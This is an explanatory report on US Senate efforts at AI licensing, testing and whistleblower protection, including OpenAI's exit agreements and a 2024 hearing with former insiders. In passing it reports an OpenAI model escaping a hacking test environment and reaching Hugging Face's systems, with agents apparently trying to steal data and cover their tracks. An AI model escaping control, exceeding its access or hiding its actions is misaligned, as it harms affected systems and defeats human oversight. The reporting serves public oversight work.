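# Senators Blumenthal and Hawley on AI oversight and whistleblower protection

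## The two senators and the gap in whistleblower law

US Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, led the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law in 2023 and 2024. They held a series of hearings on artificial intelligence and published a one-page framework for licensing AI developers under an independent oversight body. In September 2024 they heard former AI company insiders ask for legal protection for whistleblowers, workers who report wrongdoing or danger at an employer to managers, the government or the public. Retaliation means firing, demoting, suing or otherwise punishing a worker for such a report.

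Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Hawley, but not Blumenthal, was an original cosponsor. The case for the bill rests on gaps in existing law and on the agreements AI companies had been asking their staff to sign.

### The subcommittee and its 2023 hearings

A Senate subcommittee can hold hearings, draft bills and write to companies with questions, but it cannot regulate them. A rule its members favour has no legal force until Congress passes it. Blumenthal chaired this subcommittee, and Hawley was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party.

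Its first three AI hearings ran from May to September 2023. On 16 May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified beside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a New York University professor. Altman asked for new rules and said OpenAI had delayed its GPT-4 model by more than six months for safety work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023). On 25 July, the senators heard Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records Amodei saying that the law should require new models to pass safety tests before any public release, including tests by outside parties and government security experts. The witnesses on 12 September were Microsoft's president Brad Smith, Nvidia's chief scientist William Dally and the law professor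 Woodrow Hartzog, according to an announcement by Senator Richard Blumenthal's office (2023).

The two senators wanted somewhat different things. Blumenthal said at the July hearing that he had concluded the country needed a regulatory agency with real enforcement power, and he called the safety commitments that seven AI companies had just made at the White House "unspecific and unenforceable". Hawley talked about courts and corporate power. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security, and he argued that rights mean nothing to people who "can't get into court to enforce them". The pair had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal protection that social media firms have from lawsuits over what their users post.

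Altman's assurance about GPT-4 illustrates the problem that whistleblower law is meant to solve. A subcommittee has no inspectors, and the people best placed to confirm or contradict a company's statement about its internal testing work for that company. A year later, some OpenAI employees told The Washington Post that the company had rushed out a newer model to meet a May 2024 launch date and, in their view, had failed to follow its own testing protocol (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, 2024). OpenAI answered that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, though it conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

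Neither senator has led the subcommittee since January 2025, when Republicans took the Senate majority. The Senate Judiciary Committee named Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, as chair and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, as ranking member, and the 2026 roster on POPVOX still lists them in those roles. Hawley now chairs the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. He and Blumenthal remain members of the subcommittee they once led, according to LegiPlex's *Senate Privacy, Technology, and the Law Subcommittee*.

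### How US whistleblower law works

The United States has no single federal whistleblower statute. Congress has written protections for one industry or one kind of wrongdoing at a time, usually after a scandal. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 in response to the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 in response to the 2008 financial crisis. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes financial whistleblower law as always a step behind. In *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law*, the Congressional Research Service counted at least 18 federal statutes with whistleblower provisions for private-sector workers.

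A worker who loses a job after speaking up has to find a statute that covers that kind of employer and that kind of misconduct. Some laws also protect only reports made to particular bodies. Deadlines vary too. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, from the House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, gives the deadline for a retaliation claim as 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act and three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act. It says that tech workers have no dedicated statute, but suggests they may be able to use Sarbanes-Oxley or the Occupational Safety and Health Act "where appropriate".

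Existing laws will not often protect an AI researcher who reports a problem. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, Sarbanes-Oxley may protect employees of publicly traded companies with AI products, but only if they report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that polices US financial markets. Dodd-Frank adds financial rewards, but only for reporting violations of securities law. The SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers under the resulting programme since 2012, which *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) cites as evidence that insiders are worth listening to even in a heavily regulated industry. The workplace safety act covers hazards to workers, not the harm a model might do to other people once it is on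 sale.

The Whistleblower Protection Act covers a wider range of disclosures. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure shows "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if no one has broken a law. But it applies only to government employees, mainly career civil servants in the executive branch. A federal scientist who warned about a dangerous AI system could therefore have protection that the engineer who built the system lacks.

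### A dangerous model that breaks no law

Bullock and Arnold, two lawyers who write on AI policy, describe a hypothetical case. A company trains a model that beats its competitors. A routine internal evaluation shows that users who get around the model's safeguards could use it to plan and carry out cyberattacks. The evaluators expect these attacks would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to defeat, publicly misdescribes the test results and launches. An employee confidentially reports the real results to a government agency, and the company fires the employee.

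The company may have broken the law. Bullock and Arnold concede that after a disaster an enterprising prosecutor might make some broad criminal statute fit. If the company had public shareholders, its misleading statements could also amount to securities fraud. But if it had simply said nothing about its tests, the securities fraud argument would mostly disappear, while the danger would be the same. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) makes the general point that nobody can report a violation when there is no law to violate.

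The gap is therefore more uncertainty about protection than a proven lack of it. That uncertainty is enough to deter employees from speaking, because they have to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled on whether their employer's conduct was lawful.

State law fills part of the gap. California's general whistleblower statute, which matters most because many leading developers are there, protects only reports of lawbreaking. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* notes that New York also protects reports of serious public-safety risks, and LawAI, a legal research institute, points to similar wording in Illinois. In 2025 California added SB 53, written for developers of the most advanced models. It protects safety warnings only above a catastrophic threshold, which Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The cyberattacks in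 Bullock and Arnold's example would fall far short of the dollar figure. SB 53 also covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and OnLabor finds it unclear who fits that description.

Such cases are becoming less hypothetical. Sayidali and colleagues describe a recent incident in which an OpenAI model being tested for hacking skills escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the risk and warned the government.

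There is a good argument for some limit, because a statute that protected every disclosure by every unhappy employee would let people give trade secrets to a competitor and claim they were acting on conscience. Bullock and Arnold accept this. They would protect reports of serious danger made to the government or inside the company, but not speculative fears or leaks to the press. Similar protection already exists in the private sector, where federal law covers railway workers who report hazardous conditions in good faith.

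Even when a statute covers a worker's case, the worker still has to prove retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation. An outsider also cannot tell from these facts whether this one was.

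### OpenAI's exit agreements

Even where a statute governs what happens after a worker speaks, a contract can stop the worker from speaking at all. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement containing a non-disparagement clause, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it, according to the passages of the Vox story in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Unlike an ordinary confidentiality clause, which protects secrets, this clause covered criticism based on facts that were already public, as Bullock and Arnold point out.

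People felt pressure to sign because they could lose their equity, which for most of them would have been the largest sum they had ever owned. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation as a stake in the business, and this equity is "vested" once the worker has stayed long enough to earn it. OpenAI's documents allowed the company to take vested equity back from people who refused to sign. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, wrote in a letter to Altman that people who signed and later criticised the company could lose theirs too.

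Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues report that he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity. He could therefore describe the choice in public, which coworkers who had signed could not safely do.

OpenAI retreated within days. Altman apologised, wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, and said of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Leaked documents soon cast doubt on that last claim. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms, though a signature does not prove that he read the clause. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked a federal judge for permission to weigh in on Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and one, the researcher Todor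 Markov, accused Altman of lying about how much he had known, according to Fortune (2025).

### The open letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Thirteen current or former employees of AI companies signed it, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four signatories still working at OpenAI withheld their names. Bengio and Russell, who had testified to the subcommittee the previous summer, endorsed the letter, as did the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

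The signatories wanted four commitments from AI companies. First, a company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. Second, it should set up an anonymous channel through which staff can reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Third, it should support open criticism, as long as trade secrets are protected. The fourth demand went furthest, asking companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The signatories agreed to use an anonymous channel first once an adequate one existed, but claimed the freedom to go to the public until then. They also described the legal gap, writing that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity" while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

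William Saunders, a signatory who would testify before Blumenthal and Hawley that September, told Business Insider that the four principles arose from OpenAI's firing of a colleague, Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the non-disclosure agreements it required of staff. Business Insider returned to his account in *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024). Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that people who called the company reckless were offering few details. The complaint has some merit, although people bound by confidentiality agreements are poorly placed to provide those details.

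The same month, one or more anonymous whistleblowers took OpenAI's contracts to the SEC. This was a clever route, because an SEC rule forbids companies to impede anyone from talking to the agency about possible securities violations, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains. Under that rule the contract itself can be the offence. The whistleblowers did not have to show that any model was dangerous. Their lawyers at Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), set out four alleged violations:

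- non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC
- a duty to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities
- confidentiality requirements covering agreements that themselves contained securities violations
- a waiver of the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers

They asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement, make the company tell past and present staff about their rights and the violations, fine it for each improper agreement, and have it fix its culture of secrecy. The SEC had penalized companies for similar terms before. Legal Dive cites fines of $10 million for the investment firm D.E. Shaw and $225,000 for Monolith Resources.

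OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that the company's whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that the company had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. As worded, that protection covers only disclosures that a statute already protects, so the policy does not help an employee worried about a dangerous but lawful model. The complaint had the same limit, since the SEC's rule protects communication with the SEC about securities and does not cover model safety. The SEC would not confirm that it had received a submission, and The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation.

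The Post had obtained the whistleblowers' letter from Grassley's office, and on 1 August 2024 Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman himself. He asked whether OpenAI had rewritten its agreements and how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. If the consent clause had worked as the whistleblowers alleged, there should have been records of such requests.

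Around the same time, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, pledged in a letter to lawmakers that the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former staff, except where the agreement was mutual, NDTV reported. Bullock and Arnold note that the pledge did not change the law, which had allowed OpenAI to propose those terms and still allowed any other AI developer to propose similar ones. A court might well refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit can keep a person quiet long before any court rules.

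## The plan for licensing and independent oversight, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, which would have required certain developers to hold a licence and meet safety conditions to keep it. Whistleblower law can fail when an AI company has broken no law, and the framework would have addressed this by creating new legal requirements. Three years later Congress had not enacted any of it. The senators' closest bill, from September 2025, required testing but no licence.

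### What the framework would require

The framework, as the Office of Senator Blumenthal published it, has five parts. It lists things Congress should do and contains no statutory language.

The first part of the plan is a licensing regime. Companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" would have to register with an independent oversight body, as would companies developing models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. A model could therefore fall under the rules because of its capabilities or its use, and a small firm selling face-matching software might need a licence just as OpenAI would.

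To get a licence, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain four programmes, which the framework names but does not define:

- risk management
- testing before deployment
- data governance, which normally means controls on what data a company collects and trains on
- reporting of adverse incidents

The oversight body could audit companies seeking licences and work with other enforcers. Congress would consider giving state attorneys general the power to enforce the same rules. The body would also track the economic effects of AI, including effects on jobs, and run a public database where consumers and researchers could look up models and significant incidents. Its staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules.

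The one-page framework does not state whether a licence covers a company or each model, what test results would justify a refusal, or what happens to a developer that goes ahead without a licence. It mentions audits only for companies "seeking licenses", so it is unclear whether the oversight body could audit a company again after licensing it.

The other four parts are broader. The legal accountability part would let people harmed by AI sue, and Congress would clarify that Section 230, which legally shields social media firms, does not apply to AI. Congress would also ban some harms directly, including sexual deepfakes of real people and election interference. The national security part would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries. The transparency part would require developers to disclose essential facts about training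 data, accuracy and safety, give independent researchers access to data, and label deepfakes. The last part would give consumers a right to human review of adverse decisions and set strict limits on generative AI involving kids.

### The missing whistleblower clause

The framework does not mention whistleblowers, although several of its duties would be hard to enforce without them. Outsiders can check whether a chatbot discloses that it is a machine or whether a deepfake carries a watermark, but they cannot easily check whether a company ran the safety tests it reported or whether it left out the worst result. Incident reporting is similarly hard to check when the incident happens inside a laboratory before release, since there may be no customer to complain. Audits would help, but an auditor has to know that a test took place before asking to see the results.

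Even so, a licensing law would have helped whistleblowers indirectly. If the company in Bullock and Arnold's example had to give its test results to an oversight body to get its licence, hiding them would probably be a violation, and an employee in California could report it under the state's existing whistleblower statute. This would not help an employee whose company had met every licence condition but had a model that still looked dangerous.

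### Objections to licensing

The framework's term "sophisticated general-purpose" is too vague for a company with a mid-sized language model to know whether it needs a licence. The senators' 2025 bill instead covers any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that developers can check in advance. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. GPT-4, the framework's example of a model that should need a licence, would probably fall below the threshold, since outside estimates put its training at about a fifth of that amount.

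A second worry is that licensing protects the companies that are already ahead. Lawyers and compliance staff cost a start-up a larger share of its budget than they cost OpenAI, and Altman's request for new rules in May 2023 could easily be read as an attempt to keep competitors out. Confining licences to very large training runs addresses most of this worry, because a company that can afford such a run can afford the paperwork, but it does not help small facial-recognition firms. President Trump made nearly the opposite complaint in a September 2026 post, linked by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, where he wrote that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Either could happen, since light licence conditions would tend to entrench the leaders and severe ones could ruin them. The framework does not settle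 how severe the conditions would be.

Another risk is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The risk is high because many of the people who understand advanced models work for the companies that build them, or hope to. Strict conflict-of-interest rules reduce the risk but also shrink an already small pool of recruits. The framework's provisions for private lawsuits and enforcement by state attorneys general are a better safeguard, since neither would depend on the oversight body's willingness to act.

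The oversight body would also need funding, and the framework gives no budget. Congress could charge applicants fees, as it does to fund part of the review of new medicines, but a regulator that depends on fees from a handful of companies has one more reason to please them.

In a 2024 exchange with David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, raised a more basic doubt about what good a licence does. A licence does not make a model safe, but it requires the company to produce its evidence first and lets the government refuse. Under ordinary law, the government has to show that the company did something wrong, usually after people have been hurt. Requiring evidence first matters most for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, because no regulator can recall the copies. Kennedy's doubt still applies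 where nobody knows which tests a safe model should pass. A licence based on poor tests would mainly give the developer something to cite in its defence after an accident.

### From one framework to several bills

At a hearing in September 2023, Blumenthal spoke of passing legislation by the end of the year, and he planned more hearings to help colleagues understand the technology, according to *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year's end*. In September 2024, he was still promising text "very, very shortly".

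Narrower bills followed in 2025, each taking up a piece of the framework, though the two senators did not sponsor all of them together. In July they introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which would let people sue AI companies for training on their creative works. The Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* describes the framework as their earlier joint effort. In September Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act with Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois. It would class AI systems as products so that injured people could bring product liability claims, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims Against AI*. In October Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, with Blumenthal among its cosponsors. It would ban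 AI companions for minors, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025).

The closest successor to the plan's licensing proposal was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Hawley introduced with Blumenthal on 29 September 2025.

### What the evaluation bill would do

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for advanced AI. It covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system above the 10^26 threshold for commercial use. A company becomes a covered developer as soon as it takes steps to start the training run. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint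 resolution approving it. This protects developers from a regulator who repeatedly expands the definition, but the threshold could become outdated while Congress debates a change.

Covered developers would have to take part in the programme and give the Secretary, on request, whatever was needed to run it, which could include source code, training data and the model's weights. A developer that failed to meet either requirement could not deploy its system. The fine for breaking these rules would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

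Under the bill, a developer may deploy a system if it has taken part in testing and supplied what the Secretary requested, even if the tests go badly. The department would send the developer a formal report on the risks it found and could recommend ways to contain them, but the bill gives it no power to stop the release on those grounds. Some summaries make the bill sound stricter than it is. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that developers would have to submit information for "testing and approval", but the text contains no approval step. *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, written by MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, more accurately describes the duty as submitting systems for testing.

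The bill leaves a second gap because it defines "deploy" as giving someone access outside the developer's custody. The bar on deployment therefore does not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. Under the bill, the Energy Department could have demanded information beforehand about the OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face's systems, but the bar on deployment would not have stopped the test that the model escaped from.

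The programme would estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". These incidents include loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators. Some of the definitions are very broad. Loss of control includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that ignores a request to be brief would qualify. This breadth matters little in a testing programme, where incidents carry no penalty, but it would be a serious flaw if Congress later copied the wording into a law that punished companies for incidents.

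The bill makes licensing a subject for study. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight that draws on the test results, and update it every year. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements", and it may suggest a new agency. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

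In 2023 the senators proposed a licence without defining the tests, but in 2025 they proposed testing first, to find out what a licence should require. This is a reasonable answer to Kennedy's question, though it delays the power to refuse a release until Congress passes another law.

| | The framework (2023) | The evaluation bill (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models or of models for high-risk uses | Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations |
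| Who is in charge | A new independent oversight body | The Secretary of Energy |
| What a developer must do | Register, and maintain four safety programmes to get a licence | Take part in testing and hand over materials on request |
| Incident reporting | Required, with a public database | No duty to report incidents; classified testing |
| Penalties | Left open | At least $1 million a day |
| Private lawsuits | Yes | No |
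| Conflict-of-interest rules | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower clause | No | No |

The loss of the framework's public database matters most for outsiders, such as researchers who could have used it to look up a model's failures. The evaluation bill would classify the tests and require no public version of the reports. It would also give no statutory protection to a company employee who told the Energy Department that they thought a report had missed something.

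Other critics think the bill already goes too far. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls it "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to turn into active regulation. The description is fair, since requiring a company to surrender its weights on demand or pay $1 million a day is a kind of regulation. The claim about active regulation is a prediction, and it would come true only if Congress voted for it. The *Review* also notes that the bill provides no new funding. The department would have to use its existing money to build a classified testing programme in three months, with red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies.

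### The Senate deadlock of 2026

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas. A year later the bill still had not received a vote, and in September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for one. They argued that AI agents had been breaking into public websites and wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Solender describes the letter as one of several bipartisan efforts that appeared within a week of current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees speaking publicly about existential risks from their companies' products. The employees spoke without waiting for a law to protect them.

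The leaders did not share the urgency. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election, and said Congress should "not smother American innovation". In a post, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

Cruz, meanwhile, was negotiating a different bill with Klobuchar. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill as early as the following week. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. That power is much closer to the 2023 licence than anything in the evaluation bill is. But the draft would also have overridden state AI laws, whereas Blumenthal and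 Hawley had wanted to consider having state attorneys general help with enforcement.

By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill and that any committee action would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress. Kennedy, who had doubted that a licence would be useful, had his own bill to require a kill switch for AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but senators saw no movement on either proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). A Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*).

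The White House had its own alternative, a commitment to certain safety values that AI executives signed on 29 September. It included "layers of controls and audits", and Trump called it "morally binding". Blumenthal had called the White House commitments of 2023 unenforceable, and a moral obligation is also unenforceable. The day after the signing, he used a hearing to urge support for the evaluation bill, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports.

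### Hawley's liability bill

Hawley chaired that hearing, held by a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee. Most of his fellow Republicans there stayed closer to Trump's position and stressed competition with China. Altman declined an invitation to appear. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday and that the company was meeting members of both parties about AI safety legislation.

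葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that no law requires an AI company to disclose that hackers have broken into its most advanced models or that hostile groups have used them. According to the same report, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were involved in the Hugging Face incident, and they tried to steal data and cover their tracks. The framework's 2023 proposal for incident reporting was aimed at this kind of event.

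Ohm also pointed out that prosecuting anyone could be difficult because hacking laws can require proof of intent. Congress wrote that standard with human criminals in mind, and it is hard to apply when no person meant the break-in to happen. Hawley responded by introducing the AI Agent Accountability Act around 1 October with Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, rather than with Blumenthal.

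The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. According to 葉, an operator would face criminal and civil liability for running an agent while knowing that it would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

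Hawley and Murphy's bill applies the framework's second part, on legal accountability, to one kind of harm. It fits Hawley's long-standing preference for courts over agencies and appears fairly close to the White House's position. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the administration wanted lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubted existing law covers rogue agents. The bill would supply the missing law. Its weakness is that liability works mainly after the damage is done, and fear of lawsuits restrains a company only if it expects to lose. To win, a prosecutor would have to show what the developer knew or should have known about its agent, and much of that evidence would be in internal test results.

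### After the November election

After Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, debate turned to how they should use them. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He asked for a plan on the first day of the new Congress, a strong system of third-party evaluation, and consideration of a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. He also proposed a select committee on AI. He did not mention licences or whistleblowers.

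Van Hollen answered with a plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Those are the aims of the evaluation bill and the Hawley-Murphy bill. If the current Congress doesn't pass those bills before it ends in January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, fewer than the 60 votes most legislation needs there, and Trump could veto whatever passed.

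## The September 2024 hearing with former AI company insiders

On 17 September 2024, Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee heard from four former AI company insiders. It was the subcommittee's sixth AI hearing of that Congress, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. Company leaders such as Altman and Amodei had testified at earlier hearings. Hawley said these executives "always seem to have a very significant financial interest in what they're saying", and that the new witnesses would let the senators start testing the executives' promises.

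- William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI on a team that researched how people could understand and control AI systems. He resigned in February 2024.
- Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned within days.
- Margaret Mitchell started the Ethical AI team at Google. By 2024 she worked at Hugging Face, though she testified in a personal capacity.
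- David Evan Harris worked at Facebook and its parent company Meta from 2018 to 2023, on election interference and responsible AI.

No one from the companies was there to dispute their accounts, so it matters which parts the witnesses had seen for themselves.

### What the witnesses saw and what they inferred

Saunders gave the most specific account. He testified that for long periods, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other employees bypass access controls and steal OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He did not claim that anyone had. He also said that the company would start telling customers a product would ship by a certain date, and staff would then work out how much safety testing they could fit in. OpenAI was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they slowed its researchers down, because "maintaining research velocity" was one of its goals.

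As an employee, he had been in a good position to see all of this, but he had less direct evidence for other parts of his testimony. OpenAI had announced its o1 model only days before the hearing, seven months after he left, so he must have relied on published information when he said the model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. His warning that OpenAI would miss dangerous capabilities in future models was a prediction.

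Blumenthal read out a resignation statement by Jan Leike, who had led Saunders's team. Leike wrote that OpenAI was not on track to solve its safety problems, and Saunders agreed. Their agreement is some evidence for the claim, but they worked on the same team and saw the same things.

In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) wrote that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she meant, she gave two examples that the press had already reported, because she still had confidentiality obligations. In one, Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the deployment safety board, which was supposed to coordinate safety between Microsoft and OpenAI. The other was OpenAI's hurried launch in May 2024, after she had left. The India case shows a business partner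 going around a safety process, which is a real weakness but a different one from OpenAI ignoring its own test results.

Hawley then read her Altman's earlier assurance to the subcommittee that OpenAI tests every new system extensively, brings in outside experts and improves the model before release, and asked whether it was accurate. She replied, "I believe it is possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way", but said the important questions were how much testing was enough and who decided. A safety team might help design a product from the start, or it might receive the product a couple of weeks before launch and be told to do its best. Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. She said she had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions about its own progress were right, and was somewhat less concerned if they were wrong.

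Her answer is more useful than a flat accusation. If Altman's statement was roughly true, a law that protected only reports of false statements would not protect an employee who thought the testing was inadequate.

Mitchell and Harris talked mostly about careers. In *Written Testimony*, Mitchell (2024) recalled that Google gave promotions and pay rises to people who launched things. She and her colleagues got around this by inventing model cards, documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. A model card could be launched, so the work counted toward promotion and pay. She told the senators that companies like having safety teams they can mention to Congress, but usually exclude those teams from critical decisions. Safety staff are also promoted more slowly, so fewer reach the senior jobs where they could change how the company works.

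Harris told a similar story from Facebook. Soon after he joined, an acquaintance told him that they avoided teams like his because the best result such a team could achieve was that nothing happened, which doesn't look like an accomplishment in a performance review. He had heard versions of this across the industry. This is hearsay, but it matches Mitchell's experience at a different company.

Harris (2024), in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, also stated that neither of the Meta teams he had worked on still existed. He based his broader claim that safety teams had shrunk across the industry on a report by the advocacy group Free Press and on news coverage. He named TikTok as an exception because it had been hiring people whom other companies had let go.

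### The exchange on whistleblowers

Late in the hearing, Blumenthal asked the witnesses to expand on the need to protect whistleblowers, which Saunders, Toner and Mitchell had raised in their opening statements.

Saunders started with the exit agreement OpenAI had given him, which he said had made him aware of the legal position of employees who want to talk about problems. He asked for a contact point in government, because employees cannot tell which agency would understand a particular problem and be able to act on it. He also asked for legal protection that covers "suspected harm or risk imposed on society" as well as suspected lawbreaking. The oversight body in the senators' framework could have served as the contact point, but the framework did not give it that role.

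Mitchell said she had no one to ask when speaking up counts as whistleblowing and when it merely breaks a non-disclosure agreement, so she taught herself. Ideally, she said, a worker could call an agency with a hypothetical question before taking any risk. As things stood, "it's you and you alone" against a rich company's lawyers, and you may have lost the salary you needed to pay for your own. She suggested that companies explain whistleblowing to new staff during orientation.

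Mitchell went further in her written testimony, calling existing protections "virtually meaningless", as far as she could understand. Most American employees work "at will", which means an employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. She argued that this lets a company easily retaliate and call it something else. Widening the law to cover dangerous but lawful conduct, as Saunders wanted, would not solve the problem of proving retaliation.

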